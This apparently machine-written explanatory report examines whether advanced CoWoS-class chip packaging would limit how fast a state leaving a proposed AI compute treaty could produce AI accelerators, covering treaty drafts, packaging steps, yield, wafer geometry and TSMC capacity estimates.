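# Advanced packaging as a limit on AI chip production after withdrawal from an AI compute treaty

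## What is advanced packaging, and why would it matter when a state leaves an AI compute treaty?

Advanced packaging joins several chips in one package with far denser wiring than a circuit board allows. Every chip needs a package. To make a simple one, a factory fixes the silicon to a base, connects its contacts to metal leads and seals it all in plastic. Many firms can do this cheaply. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, need a package that is much harder to make, in which thousands of microscopic wires connect a large processor chip to several stacks of memory beside it. Few factories can make these packages in volume. The best known belong to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which calls its family of processes CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate).

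The scarcity of such factories matters for AI arms control. Several groups have proposed treaties that would limit the computing power available for AI, and a state that left one might want new accelerators quickly. Even if it already had the processors and memory, it would still have to package them. No such treaty is in force, so this case is hypothetical, but there are records of how long existing factories took to build.

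### From logic wafer to server

Treaty drafters count computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator launched in 2022, so it is the example here. A fabrication plant first prints the processor circuits on a silicon wafer 300 mm across. Technicians test the circuits with fine probes, and a saw then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the bare processor chips. An H100's logic die covers about 814 square millimetres, close to the reticle size of about 858 square millimetres, which is the largest area a lithography tool prints in one exposure. A wafer holds only about sixty such dies.

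The memory usually comes from another company. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that company thins memory chips, stacks them eight or more high and connects them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are copper-filled holes that carry signals or power vertically through silicon. An H100 has five working stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes in total. Each stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 parallel connections, so the package needs 5,120 data wires within a few centimetres, plus power and control lines.

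An ordinary circuit board has no room for wiring that dense. The packaging plant therefore sets the logic die and the memory stacks next to each other on an interposer, a thin wiring layer, often of silicon. The interposer sits on the package substrate, an organic board whose wiring fans out from the interposer's small contacts to the coarser ones of a server board. Engineers call this arrangement 2.5D packaging. CoWoS is TSMC's version, and "CoWoS-class" means any company's process that can join large processor dies to HBM at comparable density.

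More tests follow, and failure at this point is expensive because one bad joint can waste a good logic die and five good memory stacks. Packages that pass go onto modules with their own voltage regulators. A server maker typically mounts eight modules on one board and adds ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling.

A finished logic die therefore cannot run on its own, because it needs outside connections for both power and memory. An H100 draws up to 700 watts at roughly one volt, so hundreds of amperes have to enter through contacts spaced a fraction of a millimetre apart, and a server board has no matching contacts. The die also has very little room to store a model. Its main on-chip cache holds 50 megabytes, 1/1,600 of what the HBM holds. A language model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes, and the processor has to read essentially all of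 them to generate each fragment of text for a single user. The H100's HBM supplies about 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to read the whole model in 21 milliseconds. Server memory running at 0.3 terabytes a second would take more than 230 milliseconds. A different chip could use a simpler package and slower memory, but it would require a new design, and HBM-dependent dies already in stock would still be unusable without HBM.

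### What the proposed treaties would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The paper comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and includes a full draft of the agreement. Under the draft, nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation), and runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspection. The team calculates that 16 H100s running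 at half their peak speed would take two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would let chip production continue wherever inspectors can track the output. Monitoring would begin at fabrication and cover HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. The draft also counts advanced-packaging tools as AI chip manufacturing equipment, so the same transfer rules would apply to a machine that bonds dies to interposers as to a lithography scanner. The coalition's Executive Council could also cap annual AI chip production to stop a member from accumulating capacity for a quick exit.

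The MIRI team expects inspectors to tell AI chips from phone chips partly by the AI chips' large HBM capacity, and HBM is joined to the logic die only at the packaging plant. Inspectors would have to trace dies and memory stacks separately until packaging combines them into a single unit they can count.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a different proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. It is a story about what governments ought to do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the plot, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of the scenario's text but gives only his own opinions, outlines the plan more fully. The two governments take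 joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. Auditors in the chip factories check that new chips also go to these data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, report that its writers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

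The proposals differ in how much chip production they allow, which affects how much packaging capacity a departing state would have. The MIRI team would limit production to replacing old chips and modest expansion. Plan A restrains the use of compute much more than its quantity. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research group Forethought, estimates that total compute under the plan would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Growth on that scale would require an enormous packaging industry, or some substitute for it, already operating when the agreement failed. A state that left Plan A with such plants on its territory could have little left to build, while one that left the MIRI team's regime after years of production caps might have a few small packaging lines or none.

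### A supply chain built inside the treaty

The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence, has a draft treaty that is easy to confuse with the MIRI team's. The two are separate texts with different supervisory bodies, though their commentaries overlap heavily. The notes to the website draft's Article VI, on chip production, contain a warning that a country might join, build up an AI chip supply chain as a member in good standing, and then withdraw.

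An AI chip works for only a few years, so a sale of chips adds to a country's capability for a short time, while a factory can make chips for many years. The website's draft therefore presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of the equipment that makes them. The MIRI team's paper has the same rule and nearly the same sentence of warning, so the two texts make the same argument and should not count as independent support for each other.

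The argument about incentives is sound, but it gives no timetable. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website list the narrow points in the supply chain as Nvidia for design, TSMC for about 90 percent of the most advanced logic dies, the Dutch firm ASML for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and two or three companies for HBM. They mention packaging only briefly after that, as one of the later steps worth monitoring. Whether packaging is also a narrow point is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a state that built packaging lines while it was a treaty member and one that did not.

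### Withdrawal and breakout time

A withdrawing state is one that has left an AI compute treaty or given notice that it will. The MIRI team's draft allows a country to withdraw when extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country must give twelve months' notice, and its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment must be surrendered or disabled. A state that honoured those terms would start again with almost nothing, while one that ignored them would keep whatever chips and equipment it had.

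A state that withdraws from the treaty does so openly, so it has no need to hide its workforce or electricity use. The other members know it has left and can see its construction sites and equipment orders. By contrast, the main constraint on a member producing chips in secret is the need to conceal the work. Scher and colleagues also separate these cases. They write that inspections and intelligence work are meant to expose covert violations, while the coalition has to rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force against overt ones.

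Much of the existing analysis deals with secret violations. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a government hiding 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a paused leader and a follower six months behind. Compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, so the time a secretly advancing follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. Gan presents the inputs as illustrative, and because the model assumes a rate of compute growth, it does not include packaging capacity. But if governments have about six months to a year to respond, as the model suggests, a packaging delay of a few months is worth measuring.

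"Breakout time" also needs a narrower meaning here than in the treaty literature. The MIRI team uses it for the time between the start of an attempt to create superintelligence and its success, which depends on research, training and a good deal of luck. Here it means the time from the decision to stop observing the limits to a stated number of working AI chips. The MIRI team gives one figure for something close to this. It writes that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world had dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them. The team doesn't explain how it got this figure, which covers everything from lithography to data centres, so it isn't an estimate for packaging.

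Limited packaging capacity can delay only the accelerators that a withdrawing state still has to make, so it also matters less if the state already has enough old chips. The MIRI team concedes that its decision to let existing chips survive might make breakout too quick.

### The question in months

The question is how many months a state would need after withdrawal to reach a given monthly output of finished, tested CoWoS-class packages. The count runs from the day the state stops observing the limits to the first month in which output reaches the target, excluding trial production. A new line has to pass qualification, a period of trial runs and reliability tests, before anyone can rely on its volume output.

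Packages are the right unit to count, although the industry usually quotes CoWoS capacity in 300 mm interposer wafers per month. Each wafer carries several packages, but fewer as the packages get larger.

Whether packaging would be what holds a state up depends on the other inputs. For an H100-type design, leaving aside losses in assembly, monthly output is the smallest of four quantities:

output = min(logic dies, HBM stacks ÷ 5, packaging capacity, package substrates)

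Suppose each accelerator needs five memory stacks, and a state has 10,000 good dies, 40,000 stacks and ample substrates each month. If its packaging line can complete 6,000 packages a month, it can make 6,000 accelerators, and packaging is the limit. With only 20,000 stacks, it can make 4,000, and a bigger packaging line would not increase output.

Breakout time can be calculated from monthly output. If a line takes D months to start and then delivers R packages a month, a state will have N packages after D + N/R months, and will need more time to put them in servers. The MIRI team calculates that 16 H100s need two years for 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a run a hundred times larger, finished in 100 days, needs about 12,000 H100s. Once the line has started, packaging that many takes six months at 2,000 a month, or one month at 12,000 a month. Whether the startup delay or the monthly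 output matters more depends on how many chips the state wants.

The size of D depends mainly on what facilities the state has when it leaves. It may have idle lines that are complete and were previously qualified, which need staff, materials and new tests. It may have factories it can convert, such as older chip plants or the plants of an OSAT (an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test firm, which packages chips made by others), which already have clean rooms and some of the equipment. Or it may have neither, and must construct a building and obtain every tool, possibly under an embargo by the states still in the treaty.

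## How does a 2.5D packaging line work, and how many AI chips does it yield?

The name Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate describes the order of the work. A plant makes interposers on a 300 mm wafer, attaches logic dies and memory stacks to them while the wafer is still whole, cuts the wafer into separate modules, and mounts each module on a package substrate. The early steps need machines like those in a chip fabrication plant, or fab, while most of the later steps use the kind found in an ordinary packaging plant. The number of AI chips a line produces depends on how many wafers it processes, how many interposers fit on each wafer, and what share of the finished packages work.

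### Making the interposer

TSMC's original version of the process, CoWoS-S, uses a silicon interposer. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*, a supply-chain study from a semiconductor research firm, describes its steps in order. The fab first makes the through-silicon vias in a blank silicon wafer. A coating machine spreads light-sensitive resist over the wafer, a lithography tool prints the pattern of holes, and a deep reactive-ion etcher cuts the holes with plasma. A typical via is about ten times as deep as it is wide, so one 100 micrometres deep is about 10 micrometres across.

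Deposition machines line each hole with an insulator, a metal barrier and a thin seed layer of copper, and an electroplating bath fills the rest with copper. The usual fault at this step is a void, a hollow left inside the via when copper closes over the mouth of the hole before the bottom has filled. A via with a void may conduct badly or break when the package heats up. The holes go only partway through the wafer, so their lower ends stay buried until a grinder exposes them much later.

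The fab then builds wiring, called redistribution layers, on the wafer's top side. For each layer it deposits silicon dioxide, prints and etches the pattern, plates copper into it and polishes away the excess. The wires are finer than those on a circuit board but coarser than those in a processor. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, gives a minimum line width of 0.8 micrometres for one of the company's silicon wiring schemes. SemiAnalysis disputes the common claim that TSMC makes interposers on a 65-nanometre process, because an interposer has metal layers but no transistors.

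The interposer's size causes more trouble than the width of its wires. One reticle, the area printed in a single exposure, measures 26 by 33 mm, and an interposer has to hold a processor nearly that large with memory on both sides. TSMC therefore prints neighbouring areas with different masks and joins the wires where they meet, which is called stitching. If the areas are slightly out of line, wires break or touch at the seam. Hu and colleagues report that TSMC has used up to four masks, for an interposer of about 2,500 square millimetres, and that using more than four would slow the fab considerably.

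The fab's last step on this side is to make the microbumps, tiny copper pillars with solder caps that will connect the interposer to the chips. It plates the copper through holes in a layer of resist. Hu and colleagues put the pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring bumps, at 30 to 60 micrometres. *Trends and Infrastructure for AI* (Vardaman, 2025) gives 54 micrometres for Nvidia's H200, the H100's successor. At that pitch, a die of 814 square millimetres has room for about 280,000 bumps. A pillar that is too short leaves an open connection, and too much solder creates a short circuit between neighbours. According to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026), both faults become much more likely below a pitch of 25 micrometres because each bump holds so little solder.

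### Attaching the chips and finishing the package

A flip-chip bonder picks up each tested logic die and memory stack, turns it face down and sets it on the interposer. The bumps are 20 micrometres wide, so a placement error of 10 micrometres leaves every bump half off its pad. The whole wafer then goes through a reflow oven, which melts the solder and makes all the joints at once, and a washing step removes the leftover flux. Silicon, copper and resin expand by different amounts when heated, so even well-placed dies and memory stacks bend in the oven, which can lift some bumps clear of their pads. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, by Hou, Lee and colleagues, also from TSMC, lists this warpage among the main difficulties of 2.5D packaging.

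Next, a dispenser runs liquid resin into the gap under each chip, and an oven hardens it. This resin, called underfill, reduces stress on the bumps. The gap is so shallow that the resin can trap air, and bumps next to an air pocket have no support and may crack. A moulding press then covers the chips with more resin, and a grinder removes the excess until the tops of the chips are exposed and level.

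The plant now turns the wafer over and grinds the back. A standard 300 mm wafer is about 775 micrometres thick and the finished interposer is about 100, so the grinder removes almost nine-tenths of the silicon to expose the lower ends of the vias. Silicon this thin easily cracks or peels away from the layers attached to it. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2016) describes a version of the process at SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging firm, in which a temporary support wafer holds everything during this step. SemiAnalysis notes that the moulded chips on the other side can sometimes provide enough support alone.

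A second set of bumps goes on the newly exposed back. These are ordinary solder bumps, called C4 bumps, and are larger and further apart than the microbumps. A saw cuts the wafer into modules, and another flip-chip bonder places each module on its package substrate for a second round of soldering and underfill. The substrate is organic and expands more than silicon when heated, so the joints at the corners of a large module take the most strain. The finished package must also be flat enough to solder onto a server board. Hou and colleagues measured a bow of 65 micrometres at room temperature and about 150 micrometres at 240°C in a test package 91 mm square, which they considered excellent for its size.

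Mounting a module on its substrate gets harder as the module grows. Hou and colleagues write that existing equipment can handle an interposer 65 mm long. An interposer of five or six reticles is 75 to 85 mm long, and they expect mounting to become the technological bottleneck at that length. They proposed spreading the wiring out to the full size of the substrate before mounting, so that the final joints could be 400 to 500 micrometres apart, wide enough for conventional assembly tools. The samples were mechanical dummies and each reliability test covered only one or two packages, so in 2023 this was a demonstration rather than a production process.

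### Which steps need a fab

The steps up to the microbumps resemble work in an older chip fab. They use the same lithography, etching, deposition, plating and polishing, with far wider lines than those in a modern processor. Chip placement, underfill, moulding, sawing and mounting resemble ordinary assembly, but with tighter tolerances and much more expensive parts. Thinning and back-side bumping fall between the two. Amkor's *Through Silicon Via (TSV)* (2018), a presentation from a large American OSAT, calls these steps "middle end of line".

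Companies divide the work at about the same steps. According to Amkor's *Readying the supply chain for chiplets and heterogeneous integration* (2024), Amkor receives full-thickness interposer wafers from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Amkor then thins the wafers, exposes the vias, adds an insulating layer and puts on the back-side bumps. It has done this in high volume since 2017. SemiAnalysis similarly reports that ASE, another large OSAT, has had to buy silicon interposers or smaller silicon pieces from foundries such as UMC.

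A state with good assembly plants could therefore still be unable to make a CoWoS-S package because it had no source of interposers. A state with an old fab could have the opposite problem, making plenty of interposers but lacking the bonders and experienced engineers for the assembly steps. Packaging capacity in the previous section's formula is thus the smaller of the number of interposers a state can make and the number it can populate and mount.

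Other packaging lines also use some of the same equipment. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) observe in *AI Capacity Constraints* that lines built for smartphone processors already do deposition, plating, back grinding, moulding, chip placement and wiring-layer work, and that some of this capacity can be used for parts of the CoWoS process.

### CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L

TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ in the interposer, the layer that carries the wiring between the chips. In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. In CoWoS-R, it is made of copper lines in layers of polymer, with no silicon. CoWoS-L combines the two. Small pieces of silicon inside a moulded interposer carry the densest connections between neighbouring chips, while coarser copper layers above and below them carry power and the remaining signals.

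TSMC began volume production of its CoWoS platform in 2012, of CoWoS-R in 2023 and of CoWoS-L in 2024, according to its product page, *CoWoS*. Vardaman, who runs the packaging consultancy TechSearch International, reports that Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 use CoWoS-S, Amazon's Trainium2 uses CoWoS-R, and Nvidia's Blackwell processors use CoWoS-L.

TSMC developed CoWoS-L because single silicon interposers were getting too big. A larger interposer is more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin the whole piece. Chip Scale Review (2023) describes the yield loss at three reticles as too high. TSMC's product page lists a slightly higher limit for CoWoS-S of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres, and Patel and colleagues put AMD's MI300 at about 3.5. CoWoS-L avoids the problem by using many small pieces of silicon, which the plant can test individually, discarding any that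 fail. It needs no stitching, but it has more parts to place. The test package that Hu and colleagues built had 11 chips on top and more than 10 silicon pieces inside the interposer.

CoWoS-R would be attractive to a state with no fab to spare, because it needs no etched vias or silicon wiring. But its lines and spaces are at least 2 micrometres wide, so it needs more layers to carry the same number of signals. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Opportunities And Challenges Of FOPLP Technology*, ASE's engineers estimate that a polymer interposer needs two layers of 2-micrometre lines for HBM2 memory, four for HBM3 and perhaps six for HBM4. The evidence on warpage is mixed. Patel and colleagues believed in 2023 that AMD had moved the MI300 from CoWoS-R to CoWoS-S because of warpage and thermal instability. In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues reported that TSMC had chosen CoWoS-R for a cooling experiment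 partly because it tolerates warpage better. The polymer is more flexible than silicon, which protects the solder joints underneath, and by 2026 TSMC had three more years of practice with it.

### How long a package takes

Public estimates of cycle time cover the packaging process as a whole, not its individual steps. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research institute's model of the AI chip supply chain, assumes that a chip enters CoWoS packaging about eight weeks before it ships, with a range of six to ten weeks. Before that, the logic wafer spends one to four weeks in testing and dicing. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before shipment, so packaging would take about the last half of the time between fabrication and sale. Epoch AI took these figures from industry publications to match supply with sales in each quarter,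 and they are reasonable averages rather than measurements from a production line.

The eight weeks start when the chip enters packaging, so they probably leave out most of the time needed to make the interposer, which may well be the slowest part. The wafer must go through deposition, lithography, etching, plating and polishing again for each wiring layer, and newer memory needs more layers. Ahmad and colleagues report an estimate from Samsung that HBM4E, a coming generation, could need twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E and five times as many as HBM2. A fab with a fixed set of tools would then make fewer interposers each month. Ovens and plating baths treat all the packages on a wafer together, but a bonder places chips one by one, so a wafer with 30 packages of seven chips needs 210 placements. A manufacturer can add bonders and stockpile interposers, so neither step has to delay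 a line that is already running. A new line with no stock of interposers would have to wait for the first ones.

With an eight-week cycle, a line that starts 10,000 wafers a month has about 18,000 wafers in progress at any time. A new line produces nothing for two months after the first chips go in, even if every machine works. This wait belongs in the startup delay D from the previous section.

Long cycles also slow learning. According to Amkor's *TSV Package Architectures and Trade Offs* (2018), a plant that attaches chips to a whole wafer cannot test them properly until it has placed every chip, finished the wafer and completed the later assembly. X-ray and visual inspection catch some faults earlier, but an engineer who adjusts the placement step may still wait most of two months to find out whether more packages work. If each adjustment depends on the result of the last, the engineer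 can test only about six a year.

Qualifying the packages takes additional time. Hu and colleagues put their CoWoS-L packages through 1,500 temperature cycles between −40 and 125°C, 264 hours of hot, humid air, and 1,500 hours (about nine weeks) of storage at 150°C. If a new line needed eight weeks to make its test packages and nine weeks to run the storage test, qualification would take about four months even if the packages passed on the first attempt. To save time, a government could skip some tests or start volume production before they finished, but it would risk filling its data centres with packages that fail after a few months of use.

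### Yield

Yield, the share of packages that work, matters more in 2.5D packaging than in most assembly. The plant usually cannot take a package apart, so one bad joint can waste every good die in it.

If each attachment succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a package needs n attachments, the share of good packages is p multiplied by itself n times:

yield = pⁿ

If each of 12 attachments succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, about 94 percent of packages are good. At 98 percent, about 78 percent are good, so a failure rate of one in 50 per attachment ruins more than a fifth of the output.

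When parts are scarce, a lower yield per attachment means fewer working accelerators. Suppose a withdrawing state has enough memory and logic dies for 10,000 packages and cannot buy more. It gets about 9,400 working accelerators at a yield of 99.5 percent per attachment, but about 7,800 at 98 percent. The same packaging line, running for the same number of days, produces 1,600 fewer chips, and the memory in the failed packages cannot be recovered. Epoch AI puts the component cost of an H200 at $3,480 and the price of processing a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000. With about 30 packages on a wafer, packaging accounts for roughly $400 of the component cost. Most of the rest is the processor and memory, which are lost if the package fails.

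Designs with fewer chips have higher yields. An H100 has seven pieces on its interposer, one of which, according to Patel and colleagues, is a dummy piece for structural support. At 98 percent per attachment, seven attachments give a yield of about 87 percent, compared with 78 percent for twelve. An inexperienced manufacturer would therefore do better to start with a small package, even if it could design a large one.

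The formula leaves out several things. Faults often occur together, because one badly adjusted oven can spoil every package on a wafer. The interposer, the vias and the final mounting can also fail. In CoWoS-L, the plant embeds the silicon pieces before it attaches any processor or memory, so a mistake at that stage wastes an interposer but not the expensive chips.

Amkor describes another way to limit the losses, which is to mount the interposer on its substrate before adding the chips. The plant can then test earlier and stop work on a bad unit. But it has to attach the chips to a thin interposer that may already have warped, which makes it harder to connect every microbump.

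TSMC now reports much higher yields than either of the worked examples. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports TSMC's 2026 statement that 5.5-reticle packages, with room for up to 12 memory stacks, are in mass production at yields above 98 percent. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* cites a Taiwanese newspaper for the same figure. Both figures come from TSMC, so they are a single claim, and neither report explains what counts as a failure or whether the figure includes bad interposers discarded before assembly.

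If the 98 percent yield over 12 attachments is accurate, each attachment fails about once in 600 tries. The failure rate per attachment would have to be lower still for a package with two or more processor dies as well as 12 memory stacks. The claim is plausible given Epoch AI's outside estimates, which put CoWoS-S yield at 95 to 99 percent and CoWoS-L yield somewhat lower, though improving through 2025.

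A new manufacturer would probably start below that level. TSMC had been making CoWoS packages for 12 years when it began volume production of CoWoS-L. Even so, according to Epoch AI, the new version started with lower yields until a mask change fixed the problem in late 2024. Even experienced manufacturers depend on consistent materials. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that tight supply was pushing buyers to use several suppliers, and that differences between the suppliers' materials were making the process harder to control. A state under embargo would also have to switch suppliers, and it would have fewer to choose from.

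### How many packages fit on a wafer

TSMC's packages are growing quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, the company plans a 9.5-reticle interposer in 2027 on a substrate of 120 by 150 mm, and a 14-reticle one in 2028 with 20 memory stacks. A version larger than 14 reticles, with up to 24 stacks, would follow in 2029. The wafers stay the same size, so each one holds fewer of the larger packages.

A common formula estimates the number of dies on a wafer as πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of each die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second is an allowance for the pieces lost around the edge. The formula works well for small dies but badly for large interposers, for which the edge allowance is almost as large as the first term. It gives 27, 5 and 1 for the three sizes below.

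Drawing the rectangles on the wafer gives better numbers. The counts in this table are calculations, not company figures, and assume an unusable rim of 3 mm and a straight grid, since a saw normally cuts right across the wafer. The dimensions for Hopper, Nvidia's H100 and H200 generation, are based on three memory stacks, each 11 mm square, on each side of a processor 26 mm wide, with a little extra space. The resulting area is close to the 1,600 square millimetres that Vardaman gives for the A100, which has a similar layout. The other two areas use a reticle of 858 square millimetres, and the proportions of the rectangles are assumptions.

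| Interposer | Assumed size | Packages per wafer | Wafer area used | Packages from 10,000 wafers, before yield loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-size | 48 × 33.5 mm | about 30 | 68% | 300,000 |
| 5.5 reticles | 65 × 72.6 mm | 9 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 9.5 reticles | 101 × 80.7 mm | 4 | 46% | 40,000 |

ASE's engineers, in the Semiconductor Engineering article, also count nine 5.5-reticle interposers on a 300 mm wafer, which matches the middle row. They describe the interposer as roughly 60 by 70 mm, a little under 5.5 full reticles. A tenth would just fit at exactly those dimensions, so a difference of a few millimetres can change the count. The count for the table's largest size, 9.5 reticles, is also sensitive to dimensions. Four is the safe figure, but a fifth fits if the interposer is almost square, with one in the centre and one on each side. At 14 reticles, a wafer holds only two or three.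 TSMC's papers use a slightly smaller reticle of 830 square millimetres, which shrinks the larger interposers by about 3 percent but does not change the counts for these shapes.

A fixed number of wafers yields fewer packages when the packages are larger, for two reasons. Most of the drop comes from each package taking up more area, which reduces total computing power little because a bigger package normally holds more processors and memory. The rest comes from wasted wafer area, because large rectangles fit badly into a circle. Going from Hopper-size packages to 9.5 reticles cuts the number of packages by 87 percent, but the total interposer area from each wafer by only about 32 percent. If computing power rises in line with interposer area, a line that switched to the larger packages would lose about a third of its computing output. For 5.5 reticles, the loss is about 12 percent.

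Manufacturers are already trying to recover the wasted area with square panels. ASE's engineers calculate that a 300 mm panel holds 16 interposers of 5.5 reticles each, while a wafer holds nine. ASE says in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Panel-Level Packaging* that panels and wafers perform about equally for small interposers, but that panels have a significant advantage above 3.5 reticles. However, a panel line needs different coating and exposure equipment, and ASE was still developing its own.

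A withdrawing state would not need to copy the largest packages. The previous section's example of a training run a hundred times over the draft treaty's limit required about 12,000 H100s. Packaging that many would take about 410 wafers at 30 packages per wafer and a 98 percent yield, or about 460 if each package needed seven attachments and each attachment succeeded only 98 percent of the time. Once running, a line processing 100 wafers a month could package them in four to five months, but it would take more than 30 years to package 1.2 million H100s.

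## How fast has TSMC expanded CoWoS, and what set the pace?

Most estimates put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. In 2022 it was probably less than a tenth of that. The 2026 capacity is 1,300 times that of the 100-wafer line in the last example, so at the same yield and package size, TSMC could package that example's 1.2 million H100s in about ten days.

This growth is the best evidence of how quickly a capable company can add 2.5D packaging when customers will buy all of it. But the growth rate doesn't show how long a plant takes to build. TSMC builds several plants at once and orders their machines well in advance, so its total capacity can double in less time than it takes to build one.

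### Capacity from 2022 to 2028

TSMC gives growth rates for CoWoS, while the wafer counts in circulation come from analysts, equipment makers and journalists. In May 2026, as TrendForce reported, the company forecast that capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. At exactly 80 percent, growth over the five years is

1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9

so capacity in 2027 would be about 19 times the 2022 level. The time it takes to double is

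12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.8 ≈ 14 months

Forecasts for 2027 can be used to convert this rate into wafers. The lowest are about 200,000 wafers a month. Dividing that by 18.9, the growth factor over five years at 80 percent a year, gives about 10,600 for 2022. A forecast of 227,000 gives about 12,000. Starting from 11,000 wafers a month in 2022, growth of 80 percent a year gives about 20,000 in 2023, 36,000 in 2024, 64,000 in 2025 and 115,000 in 2026.

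Outside estimates for the middle years are close to that path. The longest series comes from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese summary of a July report by the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. Equipment makers, citing information from TSMC, told DIGITIMES that capacity was a little over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025. They expected more than 130,000 at the end of 2026 and about 200,000 in 2027, which they considered conservative.

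TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) gives 35,000 for 2024, citing institutional investors. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, relayed forecasts for that year of 35,000 to 40,000 in one item and more than 40,000 in another. It also reported in October 2024 that capacity was doubling in both 2024 and 2025, which would put 2023 at about 17,500 to 20,000. Figures for the early years are rough. The TrendForce item also gives a growth rate of 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2026, which would put 2022 at nearly 18,000, far above the level implied by TSMC's own rate.

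By mid-2026, most estimates for that year lay between 120,000 and 140,000, the range given in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The bank Mizuho raised its estimate from the bottom of that range to the top, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 for 2028, and the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid specifies that this is the year-end rate.

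In October 2026, however, two different pairs of figures appeared. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. IT之家's *曝台积电先进封装拟涨价最高20%，因AI需求急剧攀升、产能持续吃紧* (2026) relays analysts' estimates of over 130,000 and 200,000 for the same years from a Taiwanese newspaper, the Commercial Times. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* takes the second pair from a China Times story of the same day, so both articles are probably repeating one estimate. DIGITIMES forecasts demand instead, and expects customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC in 2027, an average of 180,000 a month, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

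| Year | Wafers per month | Year-end rate or average | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2027 | growth of over 80% a year | not stated | TSMC's statement | TrendForce, May 2026 |
| 2022 | about 11,000 | not stated | calculation from TSMC's rate and 2027 forecasts | see text |
| 2023 | 17,500–20,000 | not stated | calculation, half the 2024 forecast | TechPowerUp, October 2024 |
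| 2024 | over 30,000 | not stated | press report, equipment makers | 东方财富网, July 2026 |
| 2024 | 35,000 | not stated | press report, investors | TrendForce, December 2024 |
| 2024 | over 40,000 | year-end | press report | TechPowerUp, autumn 2024 |
| 2025 | 70,000 | not stated | press report, equipment makers | 东方财富网, July 2026 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | not stated | press report, investors | TrendForce, June 2026 |
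| 2026 | 140,000 | not stated | analyst's estimate (Mizuho) | TechNews, July 2026 |
| 2026 | over 130,000 | year-end | press report, equipment makers | 东方财富网, July 2026 |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | not stated | press report, industry estimates | Tom's Hardware, October 2026 |
| 2027 | 180,000 | annual average of demand, not capacity | analyst's estimate (DIGITIMES) | 聯合新聞網, November 2026 |
| 2027 | 200,000 | not stated | analysts' estimates in a press report | IT之家, October 2026 |
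| 2027 | 227,000 | not stated | press report, industry estimates | Tom's Hardware, October 2026 |
| 2027 | 240,000–260,000 | year-end | press report, optimistic market view | 东方财富网, July 2026 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | year-end | press report | TecnoAndroid, September 2026 |

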